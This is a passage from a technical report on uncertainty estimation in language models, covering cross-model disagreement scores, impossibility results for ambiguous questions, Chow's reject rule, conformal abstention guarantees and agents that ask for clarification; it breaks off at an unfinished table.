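The second row is a confident error that repeated sampling would miss. In the third row, the model is the only one to answer correctly, but it gets the same scores as in the second. The epistemic part is negative in the last row, which is impossible for a mutual information. Adding the two parts cancels the similarity among the model's own answers, so the total measures only how much they differ from the other models' answers.

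Hamidieh and colleagues derive the epistemic part by comparing the model with an ideal one, whose answers follow the true distribution. Nobody has an ideal model, so they assume that the average of the other models' answers follows that distribution. The fourth row shows what happens when this assumption fails.

### How well disagreement detects errors

The main experiment used five open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each was tested in turn on the first 100 prompts of ten datasets. The total score used ten answers, two from each model, and the aleatoric score used ten answers from one model. A larger Llama model judged whether the first answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

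| Dataset | Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| AmbigQA | Google queries, some ambiguous | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| QASPER | Questions about research papers | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
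| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| WMT16 | German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| XSum | Summaries | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |

Total uncertainty has the highest average AUROC on every dataset, although the epistemic part alone is often close to guessing. The size of the gain is uncertain on CoQA and WMT16, where the models answered about 95% of the 100 prompts correctly. With only around five wrong answers per model, the margin of error on one model's AUROC is about 0.2. The evidence from HotpotQA is stronger, because each model made at least 29 errors and the total did better for all five.

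More samples from the same model don't close the gap. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, twenty answers from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. Hamidieh and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the errors are systematic, so drawing more answers can't reveal them. (The gap is wider here than in the main results, mainly because the total scored higher.)

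The other models can be weaker than the one being tested. On TriviaQA, small models improved error detection for the much larger Qwen2.5 32B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using other models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were smaller when Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other models with copies of the tested model that had random noise in their weights, which suggests that the other models need to differ from the tested one.

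A weaker model can also disagree with a stronger one that is right, as in the third row of the first table. Llama 3.1 had the highest accuracy on GSM8K, and the AUROC for Llama fell from 0.727 using its own ten answers to 0.626 using the total.

### Disagreement matters most when a model is consistent

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the datasets and divided the answers into thirds by their aleatoric score. In the most consistent third, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones. The difference shrank as the aleatoric score rose. It also appeared among the most consistent 5% of answers, where a system relying on repeated sampling would measure the least uncertainty.

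Part of this pattern follows from the formula. The similarity to other models can't be negative, so the epistemic part can't exceed 1 minus the aleatoric part. When a model's answers vary a great deal, the epistemic part must therefore be small, and it can do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The practical conclusion still holds, because the epistemic part is the only warning when a model always gives the same answer. This conclusion conflicts with the advice of Xue and colleagues (2025) to consult a second model only when the first model's consistency is intermediate, since a system following that rule would never check its confident errors.

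Hamidieh and colleagues tested the ranking by letting the system withhold the answers it was least sure of. On HotpotQA, the models averaged 63% accuracy when they answered everything. When they answered only 80% of the questions (80% coverage), accuracy was 66.2% with the aleatoric score and 69.2% with the total. The total did better on eight of the ten datasets at 80% coverage, but at 90% it did better on only four, tied on two and did worse on four. Yet the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate averaged over all coverage levels, was lower with the total on every dataset. The benefit must therefore come mostly at low coverage, when a system answers only the questions it is surest of.

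The extra computing time comes from running several models. Five models producing two answers each took 392 seconds on one processor, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model, because the program had to load each model in turn. With five processors, the five models took 78 seconds.

### When the models share an error

If every model says Sydney, all three scores are 0. Disagreement between models detects individual errors and misses common ones.

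How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues expect that models "still diverge when collectively wrong", but they don't measure how often they do, and they acknowledge that models with similar training data may agree too much. One indirect sign of this problem is that the total had its lowest AUROC, 0.557, on TruthfulQA. Its questions are ones that people often answer with a popular misconception, and models trained on the same web pages could easily learn the same one. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the low score to the many valid ways of answering these questions, and their results can't separate the two explanations.

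They compare datasets by how much the models overlap in the questions they get right. The epistemic part of the uncertainty detected errors better on datasets with more overlap (correlation 0.72). They suggest that disagreement works best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so that models tend to agree only when they are right. In summarisation, two models can write different summaries that are both good, so their disagreement doesn't indicate an error.

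### How the scores compare on ordinary benchmarks

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that use only a model's text output. They used newer models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini, and 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three of these (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) have open-ended questions, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The table gives the average AUROC over those three datasets and four models.

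| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states, one run (four kinds of prompt) | 0.698 to 0.771 |
| Confidence the model states, combined over five runs | 0.790 to 0.825 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 |
| Ten other scores based on several answers | 0.756 to 0.783 |

The formula used to compare answers makes little difference. All eleven methods based on several answers scored within 0.03 of one another, including the two that vary the question's wording, SPUQ (0.776) and Inv-Entropy (0.756). Inv-Entropy scored lowest of the eleven, although Song and colleagues had reported a large lead over semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang gave each method only five answers, far fewer than the original version of Inv-Entropy uses, and this may have put Inv-Entropy at a disadvantage.

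Asking the model for its confidence worked better than expected, given how poorly models summarise their own answer distributions. With the best prompt, the model gives several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 1. The next table compares this prompt with two of the sampling methods for each model. SelfCheckGPT measures how much other sampled answers contradict the one the user sees.

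| Model | Stated probabilities, one run | Stated probabilities, five runs | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.765 | 0.826 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.779 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.750 |

For GPT-5-mini, stated probabilities from a single run beat both methods that compare five answers. This may be because more of its errors are confident, but it might still give them lower probabilities when it has to list alternatives. That explanation is a guess, since only one model shows the pattern.

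Stated confidence can rank answers well and still be unrealistic. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.64. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 91%. Combining five runs halved the error to 0.32.

According to Wang and Zhang, no method was best in every setting. Among the more elaborate methods, those that combined stated confidence with agreement across samples did best. Methods in which several agents debate the answer did worse, partly because agents with a minority answer tended to switch to the majority's answer. Wang and Zhang did not test disagreement between different models, though they describe it as a promising source of extra information.

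### Why spread works when one answer is right

Nearly all these results come from questions with one correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this is why the methods look so good. They prove that the spread of a model's answers must be related to its error if only one answer is right, and that this relation disappears when several are.

Let p be the model's answer distribution and p* the true one. Following Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), they define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence KL(p* ‖ p), the extra penalty for predicting p when the truth is p*. When one answer y* is right, p* gives it all the probability, and the divergence reduces to

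KL(p* ‖ p) = −log₂ p(y*)

Epistemic uncertainty is then just the surprise of the right answer.

The first theorem concerns high entropy. If an answer distribution has an entropy of at least δ, no answer can have a probability above some limit α, because a distribution with a dominant answer has low entropy. The right answer can't exceed the limit either, so

KL(p* ‖ p) ≥ −log₂ α

With two possible answers, an entropy of 1 bit means that each has a probability of 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. The theorem guarantees less as the number of possible answers grows. With a thousand, the right answer can have a probability of 0.93 while the entropy is still 1 bit, because the remaining probability can be spread over many other answers. The theorem then guarantees only 0.10 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

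The second theorem concerns low entropy. If the entropy is at most δ, one answer must have a probability of at least γ. When that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most −log₂ γ. When it is wrong, the right answer has at most 1 − γ, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log₂(1 − γ). Low entropy therefore can't rule out a large error, but a model that is good on average can't make many of them. If L is the average epistemic uncertainty over all questions,

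Pr(KL(p* ‖ p) ≤ −log₂ γ, given H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (−log₂(1 − γ) × Pr(H(p) ≤ δ))

Suppose that on 80% of questions the entropy is at most 0.469 bits, so the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the log loss on the question is at least 3.32 bits. If the log loss averages 0.5 bits over all questions, at most 15% of them can be such errors, which is 19% of the low-entropy questions. The model is therefore right on at least 81% of its low-entropy questions. If the average is 1.5 bits, this lower bound drops to 44%.

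The theorem limits how many confident errors a good model makes, but it doesn't help find them. Its guarantee is also weakest for a model with many confident errors, because those errors raise the model's average.

The same reasoning applies to ensembles. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy, and the first theorem applies again.

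### Why spread fails when several answers are right

When asked for one component of the fire triangle, a model can correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen. Clarifying the question wouldn't narrow these to one answer, as naming the country would for "Who is the president of this country?". A model that gives each answer a third of the time has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if all three are equally common in the true distribution p*. The first theorem doesn't hold here because p* isn't concentrated on a single answer.

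Tomov and colleagues turn this into a general result. Take any answer distribution p over K possible answers, and any score f(p) calculated from it. There are always two possible truths, p₁* and p₂*, such that

KL(p₁* ‖ p) = 0 and KL(p₂* ‖ p) ≥ log₂ K

To prove this, let the first truth p₁* equal p, so the model is perfect. For the second truth, let the only right answer be the one the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the surprise is at least log₂ K. The score f(p) is the same in both cases because p is the same, so it can't be used to distinguish a perfect model from a very bad one.

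This is a more general form of the problem with the 50–50 split, and it also arises when a question has only one right answer. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and only one is right, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.152 bits if the first is right and 3.32 bits if the second is, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone. A wide spread still guarantees at least some error in that case, but not when several answers may be right.

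A second result is that an ensemble's average prediction can match the true distribution however large the mutual information is. Suppose one model always answers "heat", another always answers "fuel" and a third always answers "oxygen". The mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three models. But the average prediction gives each answer a probability of one third, which matches the true distribution, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.

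Hamidieh and colleagues' score fails on the same example. Each model's answers agree with each other across runs but not with those of the other two models, so the model's epistemic score is 1 even though all its answers are correct.

### Testing the scores against true answer distributions

To test the argument on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how probable each right answer was. They started from two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question to ask for exactly one answer, such as one princess in *Frozen*. Unlike the original AmbigQA used in the earlier tests, their version includes an answer distribution for each question.

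They estimated the distributions from English Wikipedia:

1. A program searched 65 million short passages for ones that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers.
2. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage actually stated the fact.
3. The share of confirmed passages for each answer became its probability. Elsa had 188 and Anna had 91, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

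Dropping questions with an answer that never appeared left 468 questions in MAQA and 2,553 in AmbigQA. Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar distributions.

Using these counts assumes that an ideal model would name answers as often as its training text does. Tomov and colleagues cite evidence that models' answer probabilities correlate with such counts, but concede that nobody has shown that those probabilities would approach the frequencies in the text with unlimited data.

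They tested seven methods on base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They trained the probes to predict the amount of epistemic uncertainty, rather than a yes-or-no label, from the model's activations. The table shows the range of concordance across the six models. Concordance is the chance that, of two questions, the one with higher epistemic uncertainty also has the higher score. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

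| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (similarity weighted by relevance) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
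| Probe with a small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the methods as close to random on ambiguous questions. That is accurate for most methods on MAQA, especially the ensemble, which was one of the best on TriviaQA. On AmbigQA, the scores are low but mostly well above chance. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for separating AmbigQA questions with epistemic uncertainty above 0.58 bits from the rest. Many AmbigQA questions have one dominant answer, so they resemble ordinary trivia.

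Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. From the smallest version of Gemma 3 (one billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model's answers vary because it often doesn't know any of the right ones and produces arbitrary ones, while a larger model's answers vary because it knows several right ones.

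### A correct answer can count as a large error

The divergence that Tomov and colleagues try to predict is different from whether an answer is wrong. For example, suppose two models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle. The Wikipedia counts give probabilities of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The first model always says heat. The second says heat in 40% of runs, oxygen in 40% and carbon, which is wrong, in 20%. To keep the divergence finite, Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that a model never gave. The table shows the results.

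| Model | Wrong answers | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 0% | About 2.7 bits |
| Heat 40%, oxygen 40%, carbon 20% | 20% | About 1.7 bits |

The model whose answers are never wrong has the higher epistemic uncertainty, because its answers never include fuel or oxygen. Someone who asked for one component would prefer that model.

This matters especially for chat models, which Tomov and colleagues report usually gave the same answer each time, even to questions with several right answers. If that answer is correct, semantic entropy is low and the user is well served, but the test counts the question as a failure of the score. Their results therefore show that the scores can't measure how closely a model matches the true distribution, but not how well the scores detect wrong answers to questions with several right ones.

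Hamidieh and colleagues provide some evidence on that. On the original AmbigQA, where their judge accepted any of the listed answers, the spread of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.716, slightly higher than on Natural Questions. But there were only 100 questions, and some of them were unambiguous. The underlying difficulty also remains when the target is correctness, because if a model alternates between two answers, the spread is the same whether both are right or only one is.

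### Does other information get around the proof?

The first impossibility result covers scores calculated from a single answer distribution. Many methods in this report use more than one distribution, which they get by adding clarifications, showing the model its own answers or consulting other models. The result as stated doesn't apply to these methods.

However, the proof changes only which answers are right and keeps the model fixed, so the same argument applies to anything else calculated from fixed models. Even if you know a model's answers to every possible prompt, all its activations and the answers of ten other models, two different sets of right answers may fit that information equally well. A method can choose between them only by making an assumption that rules one out. For TriviaQA, the assumption is that each question has only one right answer.

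Iterative prompting assumes that a model that knows the right answers won't be swayed by an answer in the prompt. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic. On their two datasets, the method did about as well as semantic entropy. The ensemble assumes that models disagree because they lack knowledge. The fire triangle contradicts this, and the ensemble did no better than guessing on MAQA.

Tomov and colleagues did not test clarification ensembling because they are concerned with ambiguity that no clarification can remove. But they describe MAQA as the only dataset they know of with this kind of ambiguity, which implies that clearer wording could resolve at least some of the ambiguity in AmbigQA. A method based on clarifications might therefore do better on AmbigQA. Tomov and colleagues also didn't test the similarity score of Hamidieh and colleagues.

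Tomov and colleagues recommend changing how models are trained, and cite work by Johnson and colleagues (2024) on learning to predict pairs of answers. Each training question comes with two answers drawn independently from the true distribution. The two answers differ half the time if the question has two equally common right answers, but always match if it has only one, even when the model can't predict which answer it will be. A model that has learned this pattern could predict two matching answers for a question it can't answer and two independent ones for the question about the princesses in *Frozen*. The mutual information between the predicted answers would be 1 bit for the question it can't answer, if the model gives two candidates equal probability, and 0 for the *Frozen* question.

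Unlike iterative prompting, this approach can teach the model to treat the two cases differently, because the training data contains the information that separates them. It requires several independent answers to the same question, which most text doesn't provide in a convenient form. Tomov et al. didn't test it, and Hamidieh et al. point out that Johnson et al. evaluated their method only on synthetic data.

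## When should an uncertain system answer, ask, search or abstain?

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs 4 points and an abstention is worth 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

points on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so the system should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold depends only on the costs. If a wrong answer cost 1 point, it would be 0.5, and if a wrong answer cost 99 points, it would be 0.99.

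### Chow's rule

This is Chow's rule, which comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting an input. In its usual form, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of λ, and the system answers if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − λ. In the example, a wrong answer is 5 points worse than a right one and an abstention is 1 point worse, so λ is 0.2.

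Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 lets the system answer another 10% of questions. Each of these has a 20% to 30% chance of a wrong answer, so the share of all questions answered wrongly rises by 2 to 3 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require checking any answers, provided that the probabilities are right.

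*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the earlier calibration example of ten invented questions, the confidences were all between 0.90 and 0.99, so the system would answer every question, get six right and four wrong, and score 6 − 16 = −10 points. If it had answered only the five questions with the highest confidence, it would have scored 5 points.

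### Setting the threshold from held-out questions

An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can choose the threshold by counting mistakes on questions with known answers. Conformal abstention does this and adds a statistical guarantee. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), a language model generates several answers to a question and judges how similar they are. The system answers only if the resulting confidence score is high enough. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explains, the threshold comes from conformal risk control, which works as follows:

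1. The system answers n held-out questions, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, a program counts the wrong answers, k, that the system would have given. An abstention doesn't count as an error.
3. The program picks the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the target rate.

With 199 held-out questions and a target of 5%, the system can make at most nine mistakes on those questions, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 5%, averaged over the random choice of held-out and new questions. In the 2024 experiments, the method kept errors within the target on several datasets. It abstained less than methods based on token probabilities when the answers were long, and performed about as well on TriviaQA, where the answers are short.

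This guarantee counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers 20% of questions and gets 25% of those wrong, its error rate by this count is 5%, but an answer that a user receives has a 25% chance of being wrong.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead limit the error rate among the answers the system gives. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted answers and the mistakes among them, then calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound within the target error rate. For example, two mistakes in 100 accepted answers is an observed rate of 2%, but the 95% upper bound is 6.2%, so that threshold would fail a 5% target.

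The choice of bound affects how much data an operator needs. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts like these, an operator can certify with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% after 59 accepted answers without a mistake. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound but requires 600 such answers.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models, using semantic entropy over ten answers as the score. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The table gives results for five of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

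| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage, 5% target | Error rate, 5% target | Splits with no valid threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target | Error rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 | 52% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 4 | 83% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 | 94% | 9.0% |
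| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 | 57% | 8.6% |

Meeting a strict error target can mean declining most questions. Qwen2.5 3B had to decline about three quarters of the questions to get its error rate below 5%, and in a third of the splits no threshold met that target. Confident errors limit what any threshold can achieve. If more than 5% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no threshold on semantic entropy can meet a 5% target.

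The program is formally guaranteed, with high probability, to return either no threshold or one that meets the target. Because returning no threshold satisfies the guarantee, the guarantee is weak when the program rarely finds one. For Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, it found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%, above the 5% target.

The experiments also omit a correction used in the proof. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the proof requires stronger evidence for each threshold as their number grows. Dong and Shinnou justify omitting this correction by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tests hypotheses in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published procedure checks every threshold and keeps the largest that passes.

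The guarantee also depends on how accurately answers are marked. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. By that standard, Qwen2.5 3B got 84% of the questions right without abstaining, which is surprisingly high for such a small model.

### Why the guarantee is an average

Suppose 90% of a system's answers are about films, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are about medicine, with an error rate of 41%. The overall error rate is 5%, so the system meets a 5% target, but someone with a medical question gets little protection. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof from 2021 that no method can give an exact guarantee for each kind of input without assumptions about the data.

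As with the thresholds that Ashok and May set for their probes, these guarantees hold only if future questions come from the same source as the held-out ones, with the same mixture of topics. If half the answers were about medicine, the error rate would rise to 21% with the same threshold. An operator who knew the new mixture could give the held-out medical questions more weight and choose a stricter threshold. This wouldn't help if the right answers had changed, for instance because new treatments had replaced old ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) address certified abstention when the inputs change.

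### When the system can also ask or search

Chow's rule and conformal abstention both allow only two choices, answering or abstaining. Suppose the system can also ask the user a question, which loses 0.1 points, or search for a document, which loses 0.05. If it answers now, it has a 50% chance of being right, so its expected score is −1.5 points.

If the request is ambiguous and the user's reply would raise the chance of a correct answer to 90%, answering after the reply is worth 0.5, so asking is worth 0.4 after the 0.1 penalty for the question. If the reply would change nothing, the system should abstain at once, because it would incur the penalty and still abstain. Asking is better than abstaining only if the reply would raise the chance above 82%.

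If the system lacks a fact that the user can't supply, a search may help. Suppose half of searches find a document that raises the system's chance of being right to 95%, and the rest leave that chance unchanged. The system answers if the search succeeds, for an expected 0.75 points, and abstains if it fails, for 0 points. With 0.05 points deducted for searching, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.325. If the system had to answer even after a failed search, the expected score would be −0.425.

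| Why the chance is 50% | Answer | Ask | Search | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | −1.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0 | Ask |
| Missing fact | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | Search |
| Random outcome | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | Abstain |

If there are two equally likely answers, the entropy is 1 bit in every row, so a system that measures only total uncertainty can't choose between answering, asking, searching and abstaining. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about thresholds on risk. Two tasks can be equally likely to fail even if a quick question would prevent one failure and nothing would prevent the other. The paper recommends estimating how much each action would improve the outcome, and notes that Chow's rule is the special case where abstaining is the only alternative to answering and has a fixed value.

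The same logic applies to handing the question to a human expert. If an expert is right 99% of the time and consulting them deducts 0.2 points, the handover has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. That beats the 0.5 points expected from answering with a 90% chance of being right, even though the system is fairly confident. An expert who is right only 70% of the time isn't worth consulting, however unsure the system is.

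### Bits and points

The information gain from a question measures how much it narrows the possible answers, not how much it improves the decision. Suppose 20 answers are equally likely and the user's reply would cut them to two. The gain is 3.32 bits, but the chance of being right rises only from 5% to 50%, so the system would still abstain and the question would not have helped.

A much smaller gain can justify asking a question. If there are two possible answers and a reply would raise the chance of being right from 75% to 85%, the gain is only 0.20 bits. But the system would then answer instead of abstaining, and would score an average of 0.25 points, or 0.15 after the deduction for asking. A gain of exactly 0 bits does mean that the question is useless, if the estimate is accurate.

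### Choosing which question to ask

A system that decides to ask must also choose a question. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) choose the question with the greatest expected information gain. They calculate this gain in the usual way, with the question and the user's reply as the added context.

Suppose eight solutions are equally likely to be what the user wants. A question whose reply divides them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information. A question that asks about only one solution provides 0.544 bits on average, because seven solutions usually remain. To choose the more informative question, the model has to consider the possible solutions explicitly. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that doing so resolves ambiguous tasks more effectively than reasoning only about the questions.

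If the list of solutions leaves out what the user wants, the question with the greatest gain may be irrelevant to them. Choosing one question at a time can also miss a pair of questions whose answers help only together, as with the two hallway switches.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would use the same framework to choose the clarification, including the reply, that most reduces entropy. This is risky if the system fills in the reply itself. In the earlier example, "Who is the president of this country?", the model was certain of the answer for France but uncertain for a small island state. If the system chose the clarification with the lowest remaining entropy, it would select France even if the user meant the island. The system can use entropy to choose which question to ask, but the user has to supply the reply.

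Lin and colleagues describe a variant by Deng and colleagues (2026) in which the system measures how much information a question would provide about the user's intent, and asks it only if that gain outweighs the inconvenience of the interaction. This requires a common scale for bits of information and inconvenience. It can also lead to pointless questions, as in the closed museum example.

### A lower bound as a ground for abstaining

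Before it asks anything, a system might want to know whether any available action could help enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive a limit from their idealised case, in which ambiguity (A), the prompt template (B) and the worked examples (E) affect the answer only through one intermediate variable, Ψ. The three sources together can't provide more information about the answer than Ψ does, so the uncertainty that remains after resolving all of them is

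H(Y | X) − I(Y; A, B, E | X) ≥ H(Y | X) − I(Y; Ψ | X)

where X is the prompt. If the right side is high, clarifying, rewording and adding examples will leave a lot of uncertainty on average, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider a reason to abstain.

Suppose four answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits, and Ψ provides 0.5 bits. On average, at least 1.5 bits remain. By Fano's inequality, which relates entropy to error, the model's average chance of picking its own eventual answer is at most about 0.65, below the threshold of 0.8.

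Asking can still be worthwhile when the average remaining uncertainty is high. Suppose the user's reply would settle the answer half the time and otherwise leave all four answers equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, but the system can answer in the first case and abstain in the second, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. A high lower bound justifies abstaining only if the replies never leave the system sure enough to answer. Nor does it justify abstaining if a search could supply a missing fact or if several answers are right, as with the fire triangle.

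Estimating the bound requires a variable Ψ that captures every route by which the three sources affect the answer, since missing one could make the bound too high. The full prompt, with its clarification, template and examples, would qualify. But measuring its information gain means running the model on many combinations of the three, which is the computation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wanted to avoid. The estimate of I(Y; Ψ | X) must also not be too low, or the system will abstain when it could have been helped. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave the design of such a variable as an open problem.

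### Agents that ask for clarification

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents score their confidence in the next action and the incompleteness of the request at each step of a task. The incompleteness score ranged from 0 (complete) through 0.5 (at least one choice left open) to 1 (critical details missing). Agents had to ask for clarification if this score was 0.5 or more.

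Matsnev tested this in a simulated shop (WebShop) and a simulated household (ALFWorld), with 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and environment. In half of the tasks he removed details, such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. An agent that asked about a missing detail received the full request. Agents using the two comparison methods could also ask, but they reported only one confidence score. One of these methods kept that score in the agent's history.

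The F1 score combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned incomplete tasks) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about). The table gives averages over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2. The last row shows the score an agent would get by asking about every task.

| Method | F1, WebShop | F1, ALFWorld | Tasks completed, WebShop | Tasks completed, ALFWorld |
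|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 | 10% | 41% |
| One score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 | 8% | 41% |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 | 10% | 37% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |

The separate score led to much better clarification than the other two methods, but compared with always asking, it was barely better in one environment and much worse in the other. On WebShop, only one of the five models scored above 0.67. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 11% of the incomplete tasks there, and most of its requests were about complete tasks.

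It is also unclear whether splitting the uncertainty caused the improvement. The new method's prompt told agents to check meticulously for missing details and required them to ask when uncertainty exceeded the threshold. The other prompts only advised agents to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Giving those agents the same firm instructions, but no second score, would show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

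Agents that clarified better did not complete more tasks, even though asking revealed the missing details. DeepSeek's completion rate on ALFWorld fell from 54% with one confidence score to 23% with the separate one. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. The average completion rate across all models and five test environments fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be due to chance.

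The best threshold also varied by model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 on ALFWorld from 0.72 to 0.88, but cut the share of incomplete tasks GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. The models evidently use the scale differently, so an operator can't use Chow's rule to calculate the threshold from the penalties for each outcome alone.

F1 doesn't include those penalties either. Suppose half the requests are ambiguous, as in the earlier example, and the system has a 90% chance of being right on the rest without asking. Always asking would earn 0.4 points per request, and asking only when a perfect detector finds ambiguity would earn 0.45. The detector's advantage would be much larger if users found questions more annoying than we assume here.

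### Warnings that come too late

Asking a question or handing over the task helps most before an agent has made a serious mistake. To test whether agents could warn of failure in time, Lin and colleagues had them forecast at every step the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

The tests used 300 HotpotQA questions, which took about three steps each, and several hundred ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. AUROC measures how well steps from successful runs are ranked above steps from failed ones. The last two columns give the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

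| Task and model | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, step number | Early overconfidence | Late overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
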